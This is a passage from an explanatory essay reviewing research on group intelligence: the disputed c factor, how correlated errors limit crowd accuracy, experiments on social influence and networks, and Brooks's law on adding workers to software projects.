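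A split this clean is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that the original team did anything wrong. The seven independent samples add up to only 350 groups, and three of the samples used Barlow's three-task battery. Two of those three come from Barlow's doctoral research, in which a factor appeared in the 65 groups given a procedure for structuring their coordination but not in the 64 groups without one. Bates and Gupta's three samples count as failures even though they contain a general factor, because individual IQ explained it. Differences in tasks, procedures and criteria for success could produce much of the pattern, as could flexible choices by researchers on either side who hope for a certain result.

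Rowe's team also pooled evidence on how well the c score predicts a group's performance on further tasks. In eight samples with 857 groups, the correlation was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The results varied widely, from −0.15 for learning among teams that played the video game *League of Legends* to 0.58 for improvement over ten rounds of a coordination game. In five samples with 366 groups, the members' average IQ correlated with performance on the further tasks at only 0.06, and the interval included zero.

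This comparison seems to favour c over individual intelligence, but all but one of the samples behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her colleagues. Three older meta-analyses, which covered many more studies, found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance. So average IQ predicts group performance about as well in the wider literature as c does in the studies designed to measure it. About 80% of the samples in the 2021 review were also too small to detect a correlation of this size reliably. Rowe and colleagues advised schools and companies not to adopt the c factor yet and to keep measuring individual intelligence.

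The g factor has much more independent evidence behind it than c does. Researchers have extracted g from hundreds of datasets, and it predicts school grades, success in many occupations and even life expectancy. A recent estimate of its correlation with job performance is 0.65. That estimate is corrected for imperfect measurement and the 0.26 for c is not, so the real gap is smaller than the two figures suggest.

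### Two factors, or three

Several research teams have found more than one factor. In *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, a 2019 conference paper, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow combined 13 studies covering 745 teams. They sorted the tasks into five types and estimated how strongly performance on each type correlated with performance on the others. The average correlation was practically zero, and the first factor explained only 17% of the variance, less than the 20% that a simple calculation gives for five unrelated task types. They proposed three factors instead: generating ideas, resolving conflicts and executing tasks.

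This is hard to reconcile with Rowe's review, which drew on many of the same studies and found that 163 of 171 correlations between tasks were positive. Graf and colleagues used a regression that adjusted for whether the teams had met face to face or online, rather than simply averaging the published correlations, and some of the difference may come from that adjustment. They described their results as initial. In a later analysis of 21 experiments, Graf-Drasch and colleagues came to the more moderate conclusion that groups show a general ability on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not on ill-structured ones that involve planning, creativity or conflict. If that is right, the c factor is narrower than the 2010 paper proposed.

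*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports an experiment with 85 Australian university students in 29 groups. The groups took two vocabulary tests, solved pattern puzzles, brainstormed and answered questions about a short film. Two factors fitted the scores better than one. They resembled the fluid and crystallised intelligence long distinguished in research on individuals. People use fluid intelligence to reason about new problems, while crystallised intelligence consists of what they have learned. None of the three predictors from 2010 had a significant effect. Neither factor predicted how well groups ranked equipment for surviving on the moon, and a single c score did no better.

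The experiment is weaker evidence than this list suggests. With 29 groups, only a large correlation could reach significance. Rowe and Hattie's team had planned the sample around the correlation of 0.52 that Woolley's study found for checkers, which was about twice the average in the team's own 2021 review. Social perceptiveness correlated at 0.27 with the groups' total scores, almost the same as the 0.26 found in 2010, but only the earlier study had enough groups for the result to be significant. The other two predictors did go in the opposite direction from 2010. The two-factor model did not fit well either, scoring 0.83 on a common index where researchers usually want more than 0.90. The data date from 2016, and the 2021 review had already counted these 29 groups among its independent samples, so the paper is a fuller analysis of known evidence, not another failed replication.

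One of its results conflicts directly with one from 2010. The students' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with their group's score on pattern puzzles, compared with 0.19 in the first 2010 study, which also used pattern puzzles for both individuals and groups. Two samples of this size would seldom differ so much by chance. The low figure is the more surprising one, because a person who is good at such puzzles can help a group solve them. The case for a c factor separate from individual intelligence depends partly on such low correlations.

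### The defence from 22 studies

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, answered the critics with a much larger dataset of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a single general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor explained 44% of the variance, much as in 2010. The c score predicted performance on a range of other tasks. How the group worked together predicted the c score best, followed by members' individual skill and group composition.

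Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that measures of the collaboration process were about twice as important as individual skill. Groups did better when members put in more effort, divided the work sensibly and gave each job to whoever was best at it. This would be encouraging if it held up, because changing how a group works is easier than changing how clever its members are. But the online platform recorded members' activity during the test itself. Groups that work harder on the test tasks tend to score higher on them, so effort is related to the c score almost by construction, which gives it an advantage over individual skill as a predictor.

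Rowe and colleagues object in the 2024 paper that all 22 studies were the team's own and that only about half had been published. The meta-analysis included only studies that used the team's test battery and left out other researchers' published tests, most of which had conflicting results. Including unpublished work does guard against journals' preference for positive results. The pooled data make it unlikely that the factor is a fluke of small samples. But they can't show that other researchers would find it with other tasks, which was the main question the failed replications had raised.

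In a November 2025 preprint, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley reanalysed the 22 studies from the 2021 meta-analysis, which two of them had co-written. They found that a model with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) beneath a general factor fitted the studies better than other plausible models. The model did especially well with established groups, whose members had had time to learn what each of them knew and how to divide the work.

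This is a concession to the critics that one number does not fully describe a group's abilities. Research on individuals also moved from Spearman's single factor to models with g at the top and narrower abilities below it. The categories of memory, attention and reasoning come from a theory that Woolley had helped develop several years earlier, so the model was more than a pattern found after the fact.

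However, good fit is weak evidence for the general factor at the top of the model. The three factors below it have three correlations between them, and the general factor has three adjustable links, one to each factor, which can normally reproduce three positive correlations exactly. A model with a general factor will therefore usually fit just as well as one in which memory, attention and reasoning are simply correlated. Analyses of the same 1,356 groups supported a single factor in 2021 and three factors under a general one in 2025. To find out which description is better, researchers would have to compare how well each predicts the performance of new groups, preferably groups that somebody else has tested.

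### What a c score leaves out

A c factor is derived from correlations, which do not depend on the overall level of performance. If coordination costs halved every group's output on every task, the correlations and the first factor would not change. The method can therefore detect that some groups lose more than others, but not a loss that all groups share. A group's c score is its position relative to the other groups in the sample, with the average group at zero. It therefore does not measure group advantage, and a group near the top may still do worse than its ablest member would have done alone.

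Even if a general factor exists, it leaves most of the variation in groups' performance on any one task unexplained. Riedl and colleagues' average correlation of 0.27 means that a group's result on one task accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups on another. Someone who claims that a collective excels across many domains therefore has to test it in those domains.

A team may also replace half its members in a year, whereas a person tested at twenty still has much the same brain at forty. Neither the 2010 study nor the later meta-analyses establish how much a team's c score would change after such turnover.

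The most serious limit is the size of the groups studied, which ranged from two to six members in Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review. Carnegie Mellon University lists group size among the predictors of the c score, but a trend across groups of two to six people cannot be used to estimate the score of a group of six hundred. The predictors may not apply to large groups either. In a meeting of a thousand people, an hour of perfectly equal turn-taking would give each person 3.6 seconds to speak. Large organisations avoid this problem by dividing up the work, and none of the test batteries measures how well they do that.

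Researchers could in principle extend the method by giving dozens of companies or ministries the same set of varied tasks, though this would be expensive, and tasks that suit a hospital and a shipyard equally well would be hard to find. The scores would rank organisations of that size against one another, but they would not show whether an organisation of ten thousand people solves problems better than one of a hundred. To find that out, researchers would have to compare actual results at different sizes.

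## Estimating what a larger crowd adds when opinions are correlated

Crowds are the easiest groups to compare at different sizes. Because the members answer separately, a researcher can average the first ten answers, then the first hundred, and see how much the additional ninety helped. With a few assumptions, the researcher can also calculate the gain beforehand.

In the classic example, the statistician Francis Galton watched about eight hundred people at a county fair compete to guess the weight of an ox. He reported in 1907 that the median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds. That was within 1% of the true weight, according to Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*.

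Majority votes can also become much more accurate as a crowd grows. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right if each voter independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters, about 98% with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If all 101 voters follow the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, which is no better than a single voter.

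### The ceiling on a correlated crowd

Most real crowds fall between these extremes. Suppose that *n* people estimate something, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

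variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent judgments has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent judgments that would be as accurate as the correlated crowd:

effective number of judgments = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
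|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling | none | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes nearly all of a large crowd redundant. The first ten people are equivalent to 5.3 independent judgments, the next ninety add 3.9, and the nine hundred after that add only 0.7. The typical error of ten people's combined estimate is 44% of one person's, and no crowd can get it below 32%. For simplicity, the formula treats everyone as equally accurate and every pair as equally correlated. A more realistic version would still limit how much a larger crowd could add, as long as the average correlation stayed above zero.

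This is discouraging for anyone hoping to reach superintelligence by polling more people. But it applies only to averaged answers, not to the search for a solution, which *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) treats as a separate problem.

Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose people tend to overestimate an ox's weight by 20 pounds, and their guesses scatter independently around that tendency with a standard deviation of 50 pounds. The average of *n* guesses then has an expected squared error of 20² + 50²/*n*. The typical error is about 54 pounds for one person, 21 pounds for the average of a hundred people, and 20 pounds for the average of a million.

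Simoiu and colleagues cite an American football fantasy league in which thousands of people predicted which team would win "against the spread", meaning after a handicap that made favourites and underdogs equally likely to win. The crowd chose the favourite in more than 90% of the games. Recruiting more fans with the same preference for favourites would have made the crowd more consistent but no more accurate.

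### Where shared errors come from

People who have never met can make the same mistake. In Becker's account, a forecast of a share price may depend on how the local news presents the company, whether the forecaster has professional training, and the mental model the forecaster uses to turn the news into a number. Two analysts who read the same report will share its errors, and even analysts who read different reports may make similar errors if they learned the same method at university. Culture can have a similar effect on a whole population, for instance by making some dangers much more familiar than others, and some biases are common to nearly everyone.

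The shared part of the error can be large. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked groups of 40 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph who wore hats. People first answered without any contact, and the paper expresses all errors in standard deviations of these first answers to each question. Within a group, the first answers had a spread of 0.96. Their average was wrong by 0.70, but it would typically have been wrong by only about 0.15 if the 40 errors had been unrelated and unbiased.

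So the members of each group shared most of the group's error before they influenced each other. A rough calculation from these figures gives an error correlation of about a third, which would make even an enormous crowd worth only about three independent judgments. The correlation would differ for other questions, and people who know a subject well might share fewer errors or different ones.

### A thousand questions

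Examples such as the ox may be famous because the crowd did well, so Simoiu and colleagues tested crowds on 1,000 questions from 50 domains, including country populations, dog breeds, retail prices, logic puzzles and the results of future events. About 1,700 online workers gave roughly 510,000 answers. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions. The researchers then ranked the crowd by accuracy among the individuals who had answered the same question.

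On average, the crowd reached the 66th percentile on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. It outperformed a typical member, but many members did better. In the 40-person groups, about 35% of members were also more accurate than the group's average.

The crowd ranked much higher when the researchers added up results over the 20 questions in a domain, reaching the 86th percentile in numerical domains and the 87th in multiple-choice ones. The crowd was moderately good on most questions, while individuals who did very well on one question often did badly on the next. The gain was largest in domains where nobody was reliably good. It was 32 percentile points for estimates of prices, but only 13 for country populations, because some people consistently knew more about populations than the others and the crowd could not match them.

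These results come from people who saw nobody else's answers. Other participants saw the three most recent answers, the three most confident answers, or the crowd's current consensus. Seeing recent or confident answers made no significant difference to the crowd's rank, but seeing the consensus lowered it. The share of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got right fell from 72% to 67%. On numerical questions, the crowd's rank fell from 66 to 63, but its average error was smaller, at 19% of the true value compared with 22% for the crowd that saw no answers.

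Simoiu and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring. The first three people to answer each question never saw a consensus, so whether a crowd started well or badly was a matter of luck. After a bad start, crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but crowds that saw the consensus did not. In this pattern, known as herding, people follow earlier answers, and their own answers then make the earlier ones look better supported than they are.

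### Agreement without improvement

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on the harm of social influence. In it, 144 students in Zurich, split into groups of 12, estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

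When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues used an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates around their own average. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650, and the diversity is 625.

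Now suppose that both people move halfway towards their average, to 92.5 and 117.5. The average is still 105, but diversity and the members' average squared error both fall by the same amount, about 469. Convergence alone therefore makes the members more accurate without making the average any worse.

In Zurich, social influence reduced what an outsider could learn from the crowd. Lorenz and colleagues sorted the 12 estimates and scored how close the truth lay to the middle, from 6 if it was in the middle to 0 if it was outside the range. Social influence lowered this score by about one. The students also became more confident, although their groups had not become more accurate. A minister who hears twelve advisers give almost the same figure will probably treat it as certain, which is a mistake if the advisers have been copying one another.

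The crowd's accuracy in the Zurich data also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the answers. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre. The median first guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean up to 2,644. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer only 21% of the time. When the researchers averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which reduces the pull of very large numbers, the crowd's answer was closer 77% of the time.

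### Networks in which influence helped

Becker, Brackbill and Centola wanted to know whether the pattern of communication matters. They placed 13 of their 40-person groups in decentralised networks, where everyone had four neighbours. Each person first answered alone, then twice saw the average of their neighbours' answers and revised their own.

As in Zurich, the answers converged, with their spread falling from 0.96 to 0.55. But this time the error of the average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62, and 12 of the 13 groups improved. In eight groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the error hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68.

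The improvement is modest, but larger groups would have gained even less. If the 0.70 was mostly shared error, adding people without limit would have reduced it only to about 0.68. Influence did better because accurate people kept their answers while those further from the truth moved towards them, which brought the average closer to the truth.

Another 13 groups each formed a star, in which one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone and the others saw only that person's answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's answer lay on the side of the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it lay on the other side.

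Becker later repeated the decentralised experiment with financial forecasts. Individuals became more accurate, but the groups converged on the average of their independent answers, so the group average did not improve. He could not rule out an effect too small to detect in such noisy data. The gain for individuals is much more dependable than the gain for the group, because moving towards a reasonably good average helps most people even if the average does not change.

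### Answering one after another

In many meetings people answer in turn, so the last person to speak has heard everyone else. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) compared independent voting with voting in sequence, where people saw the earlier votes. They used laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people, who answered 30 questions with two options each.

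On 25 of the questions, most people who answered alone were right. Over eight sessions, these questions produced 200 majority decisions in each condition. The independent groups got 179 right, and the groups that voted in sequence got 160. The independent groups did better in seven sessions and tied in the other.

Individual voters nevertheless became more accurate when they saw earlier votes. *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* (Yang and Grenier, 2025) gives a simple example of how voters can improve while majorities get worse. Three groups of three people each start with two correct votes, so six of the nine voters and all three majorities are right. After the voters influence one another, two groups become unanimously correct, while the third, where the mistaken member spoke first, ends with only one correct vote. Seven of the nine voters are now right,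 but only two of the three majorities are, because the extra correct votes went to groups that already had correct majorities.

More voters do not necessarily correct an early mistake. Frey and van de Rijt also ran groups of 100 over the internet. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news article from the European University Institute, reports that these groups eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions but never did on difficult ones, even after 100 people had voted.

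Herding can help when most people start out wrong. On such questions, independent groups of 100 reached a correct majority only 9% of the time, much as the jury theorem predicts. Groups that voted in sequence did so 30% of the time, because a few correct early votes could sway the rest. However, there were few such questions, and smaller online groups showed no such benefit.

### Learning whom to follow

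In all these experiments the researchers decided who saw whose answers, but in ordinary life people drop advisers who turn out to be wrong. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, 2020) asked groups of 12 to estimate the correlation in each of a series of 20 scatter plots. The true value was the same for all members, but some saw clean plots and others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers. Nobody knew how good anyone's plot was. After ten rounds, the researchers secretly reassigned the good and bad plots.

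The first experiment had 719 participants. In some groups the networks were fixed, and everyone saw the answers of three others. In other groups, after each round, members saw how well everyone had done and could choose up to three people to follow. The groups that could choose had 18% less error than the fixed groups, and 40% less in the later rounds of each half, when they had had time to find the well-informed members.

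A second experiment with 702 people varied the feedback. Groups whose members saw everyone's results had 16% less error than groups whose members saw only their own results. When members saw no results, they had little basis for choosing whom to follow, and popularity was only weakly related to accuracy.

The adaptive groups passed a version of the best-member test. In the later rounds of each half, their average answers had 16% less error than those of the best-performing individual among people who worked alone with feedback. This is one of the stronger results in favour of interacting crowds. But the experiment gave participants two advantages in learning that a cabinet deciding whether to go to war lacks: the same people had the best information for ten rounds in a row, and participants learned the right answer after each round.

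### What reconciles the experiments

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) names centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. This fits the comparison between the star and the decentralised networks, but centralisation cannot be the whole explanation. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that which network did better depended on how the initial estimates were distributed.

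Decentralised influence gave more accurate averages when the estimates were roughly symmetrical, but centralised influence did better when they had a long tail of very high guesses. With Swiss population density, for example, a few absurd guesses pull the mean far too high. A randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of those guesses, so it usually helps if everyone moves towards the leader. A crowd organiser could get similar protection by using the median, without giving anybody special influence.

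For choices between two options, Yang and Grenier offer a different explanation. In their model, people combine their own judgment with what they see others choose:

probability of a correct choice = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *S*(*x*)

Here *I* is the probability that a person would be right alone, *x* is the share of others who have chosen correctly, and *w* is the weight people give to others' choices. The function *S* exaggerates majorities, so if 60% choose an option, more than 60% of the people who rely only on others will copy it.

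When *w* is small, a group ends up with about the same share of correct answers wherever it starts. When *w* is large, there are two possible results. If people are right 60% of the time alone and give three quarters of the weight to others, the equation settles at 89% correct for groups that start above about 45%, and at 19% for groups that start below it.

This explains why the order of answering matters. If a hundred people first vote independently, about 60% of them will be right, and the share will hardly ever be as low as 45%. Influence then pushes the group towards the right answer. If they vote one after another, the first person is wrong 40% of the time, and the next voters may see only wrong answers. On questions that most people get wrong, a simultaneous first vote instead makes it more likely that influence will entrench the mistake.

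Yang and Grenier compared the model with data from four earlier experiments. In the three that used sequential voting, groups under social influence fell into two clusters, one mostly right and one mostly wrong. The fourth used simultaneous voting and showed no such split, perhaps because it had only two rounds of revision. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers chose different weights for different experiments. An experiment that varied only the order of voting would be a stricter test. The model also doesn't cover numerical estimates, so it cannot explain the difference between the Zurich groups and the decentralised networks.

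### What a crowd organiser can do

The easiest precaution is to collect everyone's answer before anyone speaks. Yang and Grenier recommend live polls, written answers or the Delphi method, in which people answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. This takes a few minutes and preserves the independent votes in case the discussion goes wrong, but it doesn't correct errors people had already made before the discussion.

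Discussion can still be useful. Becker cites a 1973 experiment in which talking improved estimates while written feedback did not, and a more recent one in which small groups that deliberated were more accurate than large independent crowds. People who talk can exchange reasons, whereas people who see only an average learn only that others disagree. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that, in a version of the Delphi method, most of the learning came from people who had been willing to say they were undecided, so a poll should probably offer that option.

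Finding people who use different sources helps more than finding more people. Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 are worth 10.3 independent judgments, more than any number of people with a correlation of 0.1. If a crowd of 1,000 is worth 9.9 judgments, adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the crowd's raises that to 10.9, provided the organiser gives this person about 9% of the weight. In a simple average of 1,001 answers, the newcomer would get only about 0.1% of the weight and add almost nothing.

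It is less clear when to weight people by their past accuracy. In the scatter-plot experiments, averaging roughly the four best performers so far gave better estimates than averaging all twelve or relying on the single best one. But in the 40-person groups, accuracy on one kind of question correlated at only 0.03 to 0.04 with accuracy on another, so a good record on one kind would barely have predicted accuracy on the other. An organiser should check that the best performers stay accurate before giving them more weight.

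Confidence is a poor substitute for a track record when weighting people's answers. Becker reports that in choices between two options, confident people are more accurate only when the majority is right. On questions that people tend to answer confidently but wrongly, weighting by confidence would make the crowd less accurate.

### Signs that a crowd is failing

One warning sign is that confidence rises but accuracy does not, as happened in Zurich. The members cannot notice this themselves, because agreement feels the same whether or not they are right. Somebody has to record the first and final answers and score both later. If the final answers are closer together but no closer to the truth, the discussion has only reassured the members.

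A second sign is that the result depends on who spoke first. An organiser can test for this by splitting the crowd into several panels that have no contact and asking them the same question. If some panels end up almost unanimously for one option and others almost unanimously against it, the members are following one another. A single large panel would have hidden this, because it would have produced only one confident verdict. If all the panels agree, the organiser can rule out an accident of order, but not a mistake that every panel shares. The organiser needs the true answer to find a shared mistake, or at least someone who learned about the subject in a different way.

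## Estimating what more workers add to a project: Brooks's law

Unlike members of a crowd, people who build something together have to deal with one another, so adding more people can slow them down. The best-known warning about this comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. Over 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. In his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks wrote, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduced this sentence, now known as Brooks's law, with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", so it is fairer to judge his reasoning than the sentence itself.

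The myth in the title of Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* is that people and months are interchangeable. Twelve people cost as much for one month as one person does for twelve, and managers easily assume that they also get as much done. Brooks thought this was true of picking cotton but not even approximately true of building large software systems.

### Why extra people add less

Some work cannot be split among workers. A pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are involved, and Brooks thought debugging was partly like this because it proceeds in sequence.

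Newcomers also have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and the people already doing the work have to teach them. Brooks assumed that this training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. In a 1974 extract from *The Mythical Man-Month* in the magazine *Datamation*, he cites an estimate from Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, a project with 100 people would need almost nine years to reach 1,000.

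Finally, people have to communicate. If each person's work depends on everyone else's, a team of *n* people must maintain *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, one for each pair, as with the rope-pullers. Three people have three links, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225.

### When newcomers make a late project later

Brooks illustrated the law with a job of 12 person-months that three people must finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If the manager misjudged only that quarter, 9 person-months of work remain. Finishing them in two months would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves 7 person-months of work for five people with one month left.

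The project misses its deadline, and Brooks concluded that it would be just as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone does not account for that much delay, since the original three would have finished after five months, while the team of five needs another 1.4 months and finishes after 4.4. For the newcomers to save no time, dividing the work again and testing the additional parts would have to take 3 more person-months, a third of the work that remained when they joined. Brooks gave good reasons to expect this kind of extra work, but he did not measure it.

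The result also depends on how much work is left. With the same training and no time lost to reorganising, the two newcomers speed up the project if more than 4.5 person-months of work remain, which is about six weeks for the original three. If less remains, they delay it, so Brooks's law can hold in a project's last weeks but not in the months before.

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) objects to the law mainly because managers of late projects seldom know how much work remains. Most projects appear 90% complete for the last half of their duration. A team that expects to finish in three weeks may need six months, which is enough time for newcomers to become useful. McConnell describes a manager who adds two people in month 11 of a 12-month project, promises the software for month 14 and releases it in month 16. The developers blame the newcomers, but nobody knows when the project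 would have finished without them. He also finds it absurd that people who join a two-month-old project should need a month of training.

McConnell conceded that every project eventually reaches a point at which adding staff does harm, but he thought this point comes later than Brooks's law implies. To tell whether a project has reached it, a manager needs a new estimate of the remaining work, because the original estimate has already proved wrong.

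### A model of the communication cost

Suppose that every pair of people on a team has to stay in touch, and that each link takes a share *c* of each person's time. Everyone has *n* − 1 links, which leaves 1 − *c*(*n* − 1) of the working week for the job itself. If one person working alone produces 1 unit, the team produces:

team output = *n* × [1 − *c*(*n* − 1)]

Let *c* be 0.02, or 48 minutes of a 40-hour week. Ten people then do the work of 8.2, and 25 people do the work of 13. A twenty-sixth person adds nothing, because they spend half the week on 25 links and take 2% of the week from each of the other 25 people, which adds up to another half. Each person added after that reduces the total, and at 51 people the team spends all its time communicating.

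This model is a more exact version of a popular summary of the law. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, describes the benefit of splitting work among *N* programmers as proportional to *N*, and the cost of coordinating them as proportional to *N*². In the model, output peaks at about 1/(2*c*) people, who do as much work as about 1/(4*c*) people who don't have to coordinate. Halving *c*, the time per link, would therefore roughly double both the best team size and its output, but adding people beyond that size would still reduce output.

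The large losses come from the assumption that everyone keeps a link with everyone else. If nobody had to deal with more than ten colleagues, however large the team became, people would keep at least 80% of their time, and a thousand of them would do the work of at least 800. Organisations use departments and managers to limit the number of links, although these have drawbacks too.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer therefore thinks Brooks's law describes only bad management. In a blog post for Communications of the ACM, he argued that adding people without changing the organisation will cause trouble, but that a good manager sets up suitable ways for them to communicate. The model supports him to the extent that the collapse at 51 people comes from a bad arrangement. But Meyer also called the good manager "the one to whom Brooks' Law does not apply". No project could disprove his claim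 under that definition, because any manager who hired people and then fell further behind would be a bad one. He accepted that communication problems grow with team size, which is the part of Brooks's reasoning that matters most for large groups.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even people who never talk to one another may have to wait for one another. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a similar limit on computers with several processors. If a share *s* of a job must happen in order and *n* workers can divide the rest perfectly, then:

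speed-up = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*]

If 5% of the job cannot be split, 20 workers finish it about 10 times as fast as one worker, and no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The table compares it with the two versions of the communication model, giving a team's speed relative to one person working alone.

| Workers | Links with everyone | Links with ten colleagues at most | 5% of the work in order |
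|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 13 | 20 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 40 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 19.6 |

Under Amdahl's law, extra workers never slow the job down, but a growing share of their time is wasted. The limit on speed applies only to a job of fixed size. A company with twenty such jobs can do them at the same time, so it may produce a lot every year and still need years for each product.

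Even a small share of work that isn't split among workers greatly limits how much adding people speeds up a project, and in software that share may not be small. Brooks's rule for scheduling a software project was to allow a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, the project would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

A sound estimate gives a project a nominal schedule, the best combination of time and cost. Meyer's *A theorem of software engineering* reports an empirical limit on how far managers can shorten this schedule by spending more on staff. According to several studies and cost models that McConnell surveyed in a 2006 book, the reduction is never more than 25%. A project that would normally take three developers a year could thus take nine months at best. Meyer offered this limit as a more precise replacement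 for Brooks's law. Adding people can therefore help, but the limit is hardly more encouraging for anyone who hopes to make a group much faster by enlarging it, since the speed-up over a well-planned team is at most 1.33, whatever the budget.

### Large teams in commercial software

Brooks supported his argument with some productivity figures. Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems and found that programmers produced 10,000 instructions per person-year when they had very few interactions, 5,000 when they had some, and 1,500 when they had many. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, productivity was about 600 words of code per person-year on control programs and 2,200 on programs that translated computer languages. The control programs also had larger teams, but they may have been harder to write, and Brooks himself asked which was the cause and which the effect.

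Later data have the same weakness. QSM, a company that sells software estimation tools, compared projects that had large teams with the average project in its database. The large teams did not take notably longer, and they finished small systems slightly faster, but this advantage disappeared at 100,000 lines of code. Their software had more defects, and it cost three times the average at 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average at a million. Since most of the cost of software is labour, the extra people on the largest systems apparently sped up the work very little.

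The differences look even larger when QSM sorts projects by their results. QSM's *Top Performing Projects Use Small Teams* reports that the best projects delivered five times as fast as the worst, with a fifteenth of the effort and teams less than a quarter of the size. But some of the teams may have been large because their projects were already failing. An article on QSM's data in Communications of the ACM reports that projects with large teams tend to respond to problems by adding more people. Cutting three quarters of the staff therefore wouldn't necessarily turn one of the worst projects into one of the best. The same article gives a more useful example, a project that cut its staff from 100 to 52, saved $12 million and took only modestly longer.

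None of these comparisons tests Brooks's law directly, because they concern team size, not the effect of people who join late. QSM itself says it is "hard to tell" whether late additions delay a project.

A small team can be too slow for a large project. Brooks calculated how long ten excellent programmers would have needed to build OS/360. He generously assumed that each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that needing less communication made the team another seven times as productive. They would still have taken ten years, and the system might have been obsolete by then.

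### The open-source dispute

Open-source projects offer more detailed data because public records show who changed which line of code and when. Developers submit their changes in batches called commits. Two research teams with members at ETH Zurich used these records to study the effect of team size and came to opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, counted the commits and active developers in successive five-day periods of 164 projects. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. This more-than-proportional growth was mostly limited to projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

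The 2014 paper offers two explanations. One developer's commit may prompt others, for instance when somebody notices a bug in it and fixes it. Alternatively, a few people may make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case, the same people would have produced as much working separately. The second explanation does not fully account for the result for the Apache web server, one of the projects in the study. The distribution of commits among its developers implies an exponent of about 1.1, but the measured exponent was 1.5. A simpler possibility is that the number of active developers and the amount each one does both rise when there is a lot to do, such as in the week before a release, even if none of them benefits from the others' presence.

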